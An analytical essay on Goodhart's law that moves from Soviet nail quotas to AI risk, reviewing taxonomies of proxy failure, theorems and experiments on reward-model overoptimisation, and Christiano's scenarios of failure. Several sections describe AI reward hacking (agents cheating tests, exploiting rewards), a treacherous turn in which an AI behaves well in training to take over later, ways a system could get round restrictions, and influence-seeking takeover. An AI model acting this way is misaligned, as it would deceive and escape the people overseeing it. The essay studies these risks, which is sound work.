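*The Importance of Goodhart's Law*, the 2010 LessWrong essay about the nail factory, concluded that when a target fails, its correlation with the goal "completely breaks down". A commenter, taw, did not find this mathematically obvious. If planners reward the number of nails, every factory switches from medium nails to tiny ones. But a factory that makes more tiny nails than its neighbour still produces more value, so across factories the correlation between number and value stays very high.

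A made-up example shows that taw is right about this. Suppose three factories make 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 medium nails, worth 10 roubles per thousand. Their output is worth 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 roubles. After the target is set, they make 400,000, 800,000 and 1,200,000 tiny nails, worth 1 rouble per thousand, so their output is worth 400, 800 and 1,200 roubles. The number of nails correlates perfectly with their value in both periods, but the total value has fallen by 60%.

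The relationship between number and value did not hold over time. An official who still valued nails at 10 roubles per thousand would believe that output had quadrupled. If the official plotted all six figures together, the correlation between number and value would be slightly negative, at about −0.3. The correlation would also weaken while only some factories had switched to tiny nails. A factory that still made 300,000 medium nails would rank below one that made 400,000 tiny ones, although its output was worth more than seven times as much.

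The noise example has the opposite pattern. Over all cases, the correlation between score and goal is about 0.71. Among the 1% of cases with the highest scores, it is about 0.30, because those scores are close together and most of the remaining variation in the goal is unrelated to them. Somebody who looked only at those top cases would conclude that the proxy had stopped working, even though selecting by it had served the goal well.

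So the strength of the correlation is poor evidence of whether a target did harm. Showing harm requires comparing how well the goal was met with how well it would have been met under some other arrangement. taw made a version of this point, arguing that every incentive scheme has costs, so a crude target that wastes some value may still be better than an accurate one that is expensive to run. Losing 60% would be a lot to give up for simplicity, but nobody knows the figure for any real nail factory.

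### What Manheim and Garrabrant added

In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant left the regressional type alone and divided the other three.

Extremal failures can come from a model that is too simple. A curved relationship may look straight over the measured range, so a straight line fits there but fails further out. In other cases the relationship itself changes. An instrument that measures wind may read too low above the speed it was built for, so the same reading comes with much more damage than it does at lower speeds. Better analysis of ordinary cases might reveal the curve but not this kind of change.

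Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal failures into three types by where the regulator intervenes. The regulator can act on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. If a teacher trains everybody in exam technique, marks on two tests may both rise, but pupils now differ less in technique, so marks on one test predict marks on the other less well. The regulator can also act on a link in the chain between goal and proxy. In the library example, people who like reading visit the library, and visits lead to loans. If the council drove every resident there on Saturdays, visits would no longer depend on a liking for reading, and loans would become a worse guide to it. Finally, the regulator can change the proxy alone, as when a teacher alters the marks.

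This can happen even when people understand how things work. Someone who puts up windmills where the wind is strong may know that enough windmills will slow the wind, but the relationship between the old wind measurements and the power available still changes.

The adversarial type became the most complicated. In one group of cases, which the paper calls *adversarial misalignment*, the regulator offers the agent nothing, but the agent knows how the regulator will choose and prepares for it. Suppose a lobby group wants grants to go to local firms and knows that the funder favors polished applications. It helps local firms polish theirs and gives outside firms bad advice. The funder then picks local firms when it picks polished applications, even though the share of local applicants hasn't changed. Manheim and Garrabrant attach Campbell's name to this case, though Campbell's sentence about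 corrupted indicators covers much more.

In the other group, the regulator rewards the agent for raising the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results *cobra effects*, after a "supposed situation in colonial India" in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty, though it is doubtful that anyone did. They write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's proxy. In a *normal* cobra effect, the agent changes some cause of the proxy that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be fixed. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the agent raises the proxy only by selection. For example, a school that earns money for exam results might admit only children who would have done well anywhere.

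### Which mechanism each story shows

Nearly all the stories about gamed institutions are examples of the adversarial mechanism. Soviet managers, rat farmers in Hanoi and bankers at Wells Fargo wanted money or security before anyone set them a target, and the target gave them a new way to get it.

Soviet sheet steel fits the model of a normal cobra effect especially well. A mill's tonnage depends on how much sheet it rolls and how thick the sheet is. The planners apparently treated thickness as a detail, and the mills changed it. Officials in Hanoi assumed that a rat without a tail was dead. The Chelyabinsk managers who reported unfinished tanks as finished changed only the proxy, like the teacher who alters marks, except that they were agents rather than the regulator.

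Volkswagen's case is closer to the lobby group's, because American regulators approved cars that passed the test but paid no bonus for low emissions. Approval could also count as an incentive, though, so the line between adversarial misalignment and cobra effects is not very sharp.

A few cases belong at least partly to other types. Large meat deliveries from a province ordinarily suggest thriving herds, but in Ryazan, after the mass slaughter, they became a sign of shrinking ones. That part of the case is extremal, though the double counting was ordinary gaming. At Fort Benning, the army's bait helped hunters collect tails but also fed the pigs they missed. This looks causal, since the army's own action raised the proxy while probably making the problem worse.

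The case that gave the law its name fits the taxonomy worst. Garrabrant calls the adversarial type the primary mechanism behind the original Goodhart's law, but the adversarial model applies only when an agent knows what the regulator is aiming at. The companies on the merry-go-round were only after the interest margin. If the 1971 reform broke the M3 equation, as Hacche thought, the break was not a Goodhart effect by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which requires optimisation to be the cause. The corset of 1973 is a better match, but for the causal type, because the Bank used it to act directly on the proxy.

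Garrabrant's remark is therefore true of the stories people now tell under Goodhart's name, but doubtful for British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant come close to conceding this in a footnote, where they write that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed" because nobody had set out the earlier terms formally.

### Objections to the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law. If players' average ability rises with height across the whole range, then height is just as good a measure after people select on it as before, though still imperfect, and no regularity has collapsed. The post sees only the obvious fact that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure. It proposes reserving the name “Goodhart's law” for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

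This objection seems right. The regressional effect comes with every inexact measure. The other three types can do far more damage, but they depend on particular facts, such as a limit on what is possible or an agent with something to gain. A writer on AI risk who uses one name for all four can easily combine the inevitability of the regressional type with the damage of the others. An argument for catastrophe needs a failure that is both likely and severe, and the taxonomy doesn't show that any single type is both.

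The post also describes the adversarial type as too broad to be very useful, though its author had come to accept keeping it. It suggests some divisions, which the author calls half-baked. Sometimes the best-rewarded outcome is the wrong one, and sometimes it is the right one but the incentives on the way there are bad. For example, suppose people who earn up to $100,000 pay 10% of their income in tax, and people who earn more pay 15% of all of it. Somebody on $100,000 who earned one more dollar would owe about $5,000 more. The post gives a similar example from AI. A program that was learning to navigate a room collected many penalties and few rewards. Leaving the room ended the exercise and carried no penalty, so the program learned to leave at once.

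Another complaint is that the regressional and extremal types are statistical, while the adversarial type is about agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. The categories clearly do overlap. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial type as less clear than the others, and that he had since tried to sort out cases with several agents. His main conclusion was that these cases are all really single-agent failures caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

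On this view, "adversarial" identifies who separated the proxy from the goal, while the other labels describe how they did it. The steel mills, for example, were adversaries, but they changed a cause of tonnage that the planners had ignored. The sorting of the stories is therefore less impressive than it looked, because calling nearly all of them adversarial means only that nearly all of them involve people.

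Others have classified these failures differently. Manheim later grouped the failures of metrics under four practical causes: unsuitable data, imperfect correlation, misuse of correlations and confusion about the goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sorts cases by what the AI system exploits, such as superficial features of an answer, the evaluator or the environment it works in. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, bases his scheme on causal diagrams. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) starts from the more basic question of whether failures in economics, machine learning and ecology share a mechanism or only look alike. With so many schemes in use, applying the label "Goodhart" to both a rat farm and an AI system is weak evidence that they work the same way.

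### Goals that come from training

Garrabrant extended the adversarial type to what writers on AI risk call a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. The true goal is that the system does what people want forever, and the proxy is that it does so during training, while it is too weak to take over. W is whatever the system would do with the universe if it could. A system that wanted W and understood its situation would score well on the proxy in order to get W later. Developers who relied on the proxy would then select a system they should have avoided, like the funder who picks polished applications.

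The rat farmers, however, wanted money before the French offered any, whereas an AI system gets whatever goals it has from its training. Whether it fits the adversarial type therefore depends on what training produces.

Training may produce only habits that happened to raise the reward, rather than a goal. The program that renews every library book each night could be like this, exploiting a gap in the proxy without having a goal W. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* sorts AI failures by Garrabrant's types and puts many of them outside the adversarial one. It classifies a program that circles in a boat race to hit the same rewards repeatedly as extremal, because the designers chose the reward with ordinary racing in mind. A program that alters its own reward is causal, a type for which Garrabrant's original account had no good AI example. The post counts only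 deceptive systems as adversarial, but it expresses uncertainty about where to put adversaries in general, since they can exploit any difference between proxy and goal.

Alternatively, training may produce a system whose goal is the reward itself. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for cobra effects, this is equivalent to removing the agent's original goal and keeping only the proxy. The effect would still occur, because someone who valued rat tails for their own sake would also farm rats. Such a system would fit the stories fairly well, even though it had no goals before training.

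Outside observers may find it hard to tell a system that wants reward from one that has only habits. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* contrasts its cases with those in which a hostile user provokes the bad behaviour, and traces the threat to the model's "own optimisation objective". That rules out an outside adversary, but it doesn't settle whether the model wants anything, since a habit that raises the reward and a desire for reward can lead to the same exploit.

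A treacherous turn requires more than either of these. The system must have a goal other than the reward, and must behave well as a way to achieve it. One argument that this could happen is that training searches a vast range of possible programs, some of which would score well for exactly this reason. This argument supports the possibility of such a system, but how likely training is to find one depends on how training works. The stories can't be used to estimate that likelihood, because they take the agent's goal as given. It is obvious why a villager in Hanoi wanted money, but in the AI case the origin of W is the main thing to explain.

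If a trained system has no goal W of its own, the stories still show that a proxy can be easier to produce than the goal, but lessons that depend on motives don't carry over. Garrabrant suggests keeping a proxy secret from employees, though not as a defence against a superintelligence. Some commenters on the 2010 essay had the same idea, and someone replied that managers would tell their subordinates what the target was. Secrecy fails for a more basic reason with a system in training, which can exploit a proxy without knowing what it is.

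*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a closer human comparison, an institution that selects people without anybody scheming. Universities hire and promote scientists largely by how much they publish, and journals prefer positive results. Small, careless studies take few resources and produce many false positives. Researchers who run them publish more, so they are more likely to get their own laboratories and train students in the same methods. In the paper's computer model of competing laboratories, methods got worse and false discoveries became more common even though nobody cheated. Repeating earlier studies slowed the decline but didn't stop it. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a later study of the same process, adds that this selection needs only a bottleneck in hiring or promotion and a link between getting through it and a metric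 people could exploit.

Like training, this process makes whatever scores well more common. It is also much less benign than the noise example. Carelessness raises the number of papers while lowering their reliability, so it does not act like independent noise. Selection also repeats in each generation of scientists, so the damage can accumulate.

The evidence from real science is weaker than the model. Smaldino and McElreath used 44 reviews of published research in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, to examine how likely studies were to detect a small effect that really existed. The average chance was 24%, and it had not risen in five decades despite repeated appeals for better-designed studies. Meanwhile, competition over publications seems to have become fiercer. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published 22 papers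 on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005.

The model predicts a decline, but the data show a flat line, and scientists who knowingly cut corners to further their careers could produce the same figures. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the data are not conclusive. Their model does establish that a proxy can ruin what it is supposed to measure even when everyone involved is honest.

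## Whether stronger optimisation makes a flawed proxy catastrophic

In Smaldino and McElreath's model of science, the worst result of a bad proxy was unreliable research. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe also relies on premise 3, that stronger optimisers push the proxy and the true goal further apart, and premise 4, that a capable enough optimiser makes the loss catastrophic. Stories about institutions can't test either premise. Researchers have instead used mathematical models and experiments on AI systems.

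Many of the theoretical results compare an outcome with the best possible one. This makes it hard to tell whether an outcome is catastrophic or merely disappointing, since it can fall far short of the best and still be an improvement. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) suggest two other reference points. Baseline value is the value people would get if nobody deployed the system. Orthogonal value is the value they would get from a world unrelated to their preferences, such as a random arrangement of its contents. An outcome is more catastrophic the further it falls from baseline value towards orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but the resulting fall is very small on this scale.

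### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a robot that keeps changing the world to raise a proxy for what people value. They describe the world by a list of attributes, only some of which the proxy counts. More of any attribute is better, but it also uses more of a limited stock of resources, and each attribute has a minimum level.

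Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True value is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and resources allow only states in which 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of happiness or beauty therefore costs twice as much as the one before. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. If the world starts with 3 of each, the robot might take it through these states:

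| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the robot uses spare resources, and true value rises. Once these run out, it has to take resources from beauty. Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, and giving up the last adds only 0.08. The proxy rises at every step, but true value ends up lower than at the start. If the orthogonal value is 0, true value has fallen about 29% of the way towards it, which is bad but perhaps not a catastrophe.

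How bad the outcome gets depends on how low beauty can fall. If the minimum were −100, the robot would reduce beauty to that level to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and true value would be about −96.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises this. For every incomplete proxy and every level of utility, however low, the robot eventually pushes true utility down to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. This is guaranteed only under a condition called compactness, which roughly means that, for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either unaffordable or below that level.

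Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Whichever two attributes went into the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level. But the loss is limited here. If no attribute can go below zero, maximising revenue plus engagement gives a true utility of about 14.1, compared with a maximum of 20.

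Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem also needs a low floor. If the world in the table had started with 2 units of each attribute, the robot would have raised true value from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, and proxies can fail with those functions too.

Neth's replacement, "Actual Balance", requires only that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Both conditions are easy to believe of something like breathable air. If they hold, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. The result covers only the end state, so it doesn't show how long the process takes or how much worse off people will be.

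The theorems also assume that nobody changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can reach the best possible state by regularly updating it, if the robot leaves the omitted attributes alone between updates. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute, and people use proxies because they can't do that. A more modest policy is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse and then try a better proxy. This avoids the decline shown in the table, as long as people notice when things get worse and the system doesn't prevent them from switching it off.

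### When valued things come together

In 2022 Sam Marks, who works on AI safety, objected to the assumption that the robot can vary each attribute separately, subject only to limited resources. He argued that many things people value are highly correlated across easily reached states of the world. An agent chooses actions rather than states, and a single action affects many attributes at once. The more attributes the proxy includes, the harder it is to raise them all without raising the ones it leaves out.

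Suppose the robot in the table can raise happiness only in ways that raise beauty equally. It then stops at about 3.32 units of each, which is the best available state, even though its proxy ignores beauty.

Marks accepted that a more capable system would find ways to separate the attributes. A proxy is safe if its error stays within a certain margin, and that margin shrinks as capability grows. But systems that learn their proxies from people may also learn them more accurately as they become more capable. Marks therefore did not think it obvious whether proxies would improve fast enough to stay within the shrinking margin.

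This reply seems right to make premise 3 an empirical question. Its second half needs a qualification, because understanding what people want is not enough, as the rat farmers in Hanoi illustrate. Better understanding helps only if it improves the score the system pursues, as it might when developers learn that score from human feedback.

One reader answered that the burden of proof is on the optimists, because the race goes well in fewer possible worlds than it goes badly. But the number of ways to fail doesn't determine how likely failure is. Far more possible bridge designs would fall down than stand, yet most bridges stand because engineers don't choose designs at random.

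Another reader thought that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell should have picked a realistic setting and tested whether Goodhart's law caused trouble there, instead of picking one where unavoidable trade-offs guaranteed that it would. This reader still thought the paper was good, but as a metaphor that makes some intuitions precise.

### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a more realistic model would need to test a claim they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". Its weak version is that almost any goal, if pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the claim is true.

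The argument for catastrophe has four steps. People can't specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms. A system with a slightly wrong goal has reason to disrupt its environment, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Enough disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings. Finally, restrictions on the system's actions would fail if it were powerful enough. A robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, or rub out the chalk.

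To evaluate this argument, Kovarik and colleagues say, a model has to include what each step is about:

- Human concepts can't be basic parts of the model, as they would be if the system had one button for "help" and another for "harm".
- The system must be able to take apart almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- There must be at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents to influence, copies the system can make of itself, restrictions it can tamper with, or effects that its designers didn't know about.

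Researchers must also have chosen the model mainly because it is reasonably accurate, not because it gives a particular result. This is close to the second reader's complaint about Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The example of happiness and beauty fails most of these tests because happiness is a number that the robot adjusts directly, nobody in the model can die, and the robot can't tamper with the resource limit.

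Each condition makes a model harder to analyse, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated for proofs. Experiments might require building the systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction risk from AI might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real. If so, the lack of a rigorous proof of danger is only weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of danger either. Kovarik and colleagues have not shown that a suitable model must be intractable, and they allow that researchers might be able to split the problem into parts and solve them separately.

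The weak version of the law is also easy to confuse with a much stronger claim, the uniform version. Under the weak version, some amount of optimisation is fatal for each wrong goal, but that amount can differ from goal to goal. The uniform version is that a single amount is fatal for all of them.

Suppose the first goal on a list becomes fatal at 10 units of optimisation, the second at 20, the third at 30, and so on without end. Every goal has a fatal amount, but no single amount is fatal for all of them. If the list is finite, the largest of these amounts is fatal for every goal, but it may be far more than anyone could apply.

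A person who accepts the weak version can therefore consistently believe that AI poses no danger of extinction. They might think that nobody can reach the fatal amounts, or that people will correct each goal in time. In Marks's terms, a better proxy would have a higher fatal amount, but neither version of the law can be used to predict whether systems will reach it, because neither includes any numbers. The word "almost" is also needed, since a system whose only goal is to shut down immediately would be harmless.

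### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) gives a quantitative theorem on how much information about human preferences an objective must contain for the result to be safe. The theorem covers a system that has a fixed objective scoring only outcomes and that knows its environment well enough to maximise this score. In this model, the danger comes from competence, because a system that acts at random can't achieve anything and so is harmless.

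Their lower bound has the form

bits of information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the best chance a capable system has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D depends on how much better a safe result is than the result of maximising an arbitrary objective. Dividing by p matters because most outcomes are out of reach, so the objective has to specify many safe ones as alternatives.

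For example, suppose a result is safe if it is worth at least 0.5, an arbitrary objective leads to results worth about 0.01, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3, and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, or the plain text of a short novel, which developers could easily supply. If p is one in a trillion, the objective needs at least about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues imagine much larger quantities, with outcomes that each take terabytes to describe and a plan that covers millions or billions of them. They offer these figures as an interpretation, not a measurement, and the theorem's practical meaning depends heavily on them.

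The result depends even more on the assumption that one outcome's value gives no information about any other's. Somebody who learns that people dislike one kind of famine can guess that they dislike others. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the required information would still be enormous. But this version assumes that one group's value gives no information about another's. If a few large groups covered most of what matters, such as worlds where people are alive and well and worlds where they are not, the bound on the required information could be small.

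The same paper has a more encouraging result, named "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, optimising an objective that contains very little information can still improve on the starting point if the optimisation is weak enough. The paper also notes that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that developers can usually patch a particular failure once they find it. Its theorem is about a system that maximises a fixed objective. But developers often train a system for only a limited time, and the resulting system may not maximise anything.

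*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which a small error in the proxy is enough to keep a system from ever reaching its goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, but the system then needs about 1,000 steps to get into position again, so it averages about 0.1 per step. The proxy is correct except that it also gives 5 per step for waiting at a useful intermediate point. A system that maximises its average proxy reward will wait there forever. The example shows that this can happen, but whether the error counts as small depends on the comparison, since 5 is a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal but fifty times the average reward per step from pursuing it.

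### Optimising against a reward model

Experiments can test real proxies, but only at levels of optimisation that are safe to try. To train a chatbot, developers often build a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

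A large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), replaced human judges because asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. Its "gold" score represented the true goal. The proxies were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons between pairs of answers.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies in two ways. In *best-of-n*, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that its answers score higher on the proxy. They used *KL divergence* to measure how far each method moved the answers from the original model's. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6, and picking from 60,000 gives about 10.

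If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α is how fast the answers improve at first, and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. Both curves rise and then fall. The gold score in the first formula peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The gain in the second formula is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons also held up better. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

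Simple random error in the proxy would slow the gains but not reverse them. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They did not expect the models of 2022 to be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. The gold score was also only another model's output. Under the formulas, that score falls without limit, but this part of the curve is an extrapolation.

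The same pattern appears in some newer methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgement of the answers as the true score. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

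A larger study in September 2026 added the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it also held when the comparisons contained random mistakes.

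This quantifies Marks's race between the proxy and the optimiser. Developers should let K grow only about as fast as log M, because more optimisation than that gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. To double K safely, they have to square the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, 10,000 comparisons support a K of about 9, and a K of 18 needs 100 million. If systems could learn human values only by collecting more comparisons, the proxy would struggle to keep up with the optimiser. But the experiments tested only one kind of feedback on chatbot answers, and a system that learned about people in other ways might do better.

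The formula also implies a maximum benefit, but it doesn't predict a disaster beyond that point. At the maximum, the chatbot is still better than the one the developers started with.

### Rare, enormous errors

The shape of the proxy's errors matters as well as their typical size. A distribution has *light tails* if extreme values are vanishingly rare, as with human height, and *heavy tails* if they are common enough to dominate the average, as with wealth. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises that, if the errors are independent of the true goal, any amount of optimisation is safe when they have light tails but not when they have heavy ones.

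*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved results of this kind for chatbot training. Developers often penalise a chatbot's KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the proxy stays reliable while the two are close. Suppose that one in a million of the original model's answers triggers a fault in the reward model and scores a million points. If training raises that rate to one in a thousand and leaves the other answers the same, the average score rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, far below the values in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the penalty barely increases. The answers are no better on average than before.

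If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality instead rises without limit as developers relax the penalty, provided there is no limit to how good an answer can be. Kwa and colleagues point out that real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi's *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* has since proposed a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

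Kwa and colleagues also checked two reward models for heavy tails, using tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the tests was ambiguous. They then searched for texts that one of the models would wrongly give a very high score. The best texts they found were very unlikely and scored only modestly, so a chatbot that used them 1% of the time would reach a KL divergence of 13 and gain almost no extra reward. This suggests that the errors have light tails too, but the evidence covers only two fairly small models.

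Aouad and colleagues' results weakly support the same conclusion. They found that optimising against a reward model is much like picking the best of many draws from a bell curve, which has light tails. Their bell curve describes the gold scores, not the proxy's errors, but it would probably not have fitted well if enormous errors were frequent.

In Kwa and colleagues' theorems, a "catastrophic" outcome is one in which true quality falls back to where it was before training. This isn't a catastrophe on the scale that Marklund and colleagues propose, because people are no worse off than if nobody had optimised anything. Reward hacking also doesn't require heavy tails. The theorems don't apply to a test that awards one point for a pass, because it can't produce an enormous score, but Baker and colleagues' coding agent still found ways to cheat its tests.

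### Which versions of the premise have support

Experiments with reward models now give good support to the claim that increasing pressure on a fixed proxy eventually stops helping and can lower the true score. But premise 3 is about more capable optimisers, and capability is different from pressure. Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger model gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

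This is evidence against the simplest form of premise 3, although it comes from only two sizes of model. But Baker and colleagues saw more complex hacks as they scaled up the training of coding agents. The results may differ because Gao and colleagues' models could only write answers for a proxy to score, while the coding agents could look for bugs in the tests that graded them. If so, greater capability makes a flawed proxy worse mainly when the system can interfere with the scoring.

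There is a proof that optimisation leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but it covers only a system that can give up some valued things to get more of others while nobody corrects its proxy. Proofs of something closer to catastrophe need stronger assumptions, such as very low minimum levels for the things people value, or values that reveal nothing about one another. These results make premise 4 a serious possibility, but they don't show that it holds for systems people are likely to build.

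Both versions of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law remain conjectures, and the uniform version is much more doubtful. The experiments can't settle either version, because the worst outcome in any of them was a poor answer. Aouad and colleagues have begun to estimate how much optimisation a given proxy can take, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a system that acts in the world over months and can affect how people judge it.

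## Scenarios in which proxies lead to disaster

Nobody can yet calculate how far powerful AI systems could optimise a proxy across a whole society before it failed, but several writers have described how such a society might fail. The best-known account is *What failure looks like* (2019), a two-part essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend. In Part I, society gets more of whatever it can measure and slowly loses control of its future. In Part II, influence-seeking AI systems spread until they can take over. Christiano thought that a catastrophe would probably not start with one malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone.

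### Getting what you can measure

Part I begins by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test many approaches and see which ones work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping him decide, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

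Institutional history supports this step in Christiano's argument well, though he gives no examples himself. Soviet planners counted tons of steel and Wells Fargo executives counted accounts, and both numbers rose without customers getting much more of what they needed.

Christiano expects AI systems to widen the gap between how well we can achieve goals that are easy to measure and how well we can achieve goals that are not, because these systems can search through a huge number of strategies. This is plausible for any system that learns by trial and error from a score. A chatbot can help a voter compare candidates' records, but its developers can check whether he liked the answer far more easily than whether he voted more wisely.

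Christiano then conjectures that human reasoning will become weak compared with the reasoning that AI systems develop through trial and error, and that easily measured goals will determine society's direction. One reader of the essay expected the problem to be solved by default, because people could use capable AI systems to improve their own reasoning.

The proxies in Christiano's scenario fail in familiar ways. Companies pursue profit, which is supposed to reflect value to customers, and eventually make it mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces hide their failures and suppress complaints so that people feel safe. There are small precedents, such as the Wells Fargo employees who kept satisfaction surveys from reaching customers, but they show only that some organisations do such things some of the time. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated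 that one in ten companies commits securities fraud, but an economy in which profit comes mostly from manipulation and theft would be far more corrupt than that. Christiano says this would happen "eventually" but barely explains how.

Christiano thinks nobody would correct these problems in time. In his scenario, people at first notice them, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. Later the world becomes too complicated for people to understand, so they leave the repairs to AI systems too, which pursue yet another measurable goal. Millions of systems whose scores would suffer then oppose larger reforms. Wells Fargo offers a partial precedent, since a manager there turned the bank's check on the quality of sales into another quota. But a newspaper and several regulators could still find out what the bank was doing, and it is conjecture that no such outsiders would be left in Christiano's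 scenario.

Christiano doesn't expect a clear moment of alarm. People would get richer for a while, experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and countries that slowed down would fall behind. John Wentworth argues that consumers already miss a simpler problem, a basic flaw in air conditioners. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said people could not reverse the changes later because nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the world would by then be AI systems, which would not want a reversal. A system trained to raise profits would oppose a reform that lowered them, much as lobbyists do now, even if it had no desire for power as such.

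In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano admitted that Part I is misleading about time. It describes the last period in which people could still have acted, but this period could look very short to an onlooker, with robots taking over perhaps about a year later. He also said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Systems that seek influence

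Christiano begins Part II with a general argument about selection. Organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth all tend to increase their own influence, so they come to dominate a large system unless something holds them back. "Influence" here includes control of armies as well as the power to persuade. Careless laboratories spread in a similar way in Smaldino and McElreath's model of science.

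The scenario also depends on training producing AI systems of this kind. A system that wanted influence would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get it. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and only a few match what its designers intended. But training changes successful systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. He found it "very plausible" that influence-seeking systems would appear by default. Stories about institutions cannot support this claim about machine learning, because the people in those stories already had their motives.

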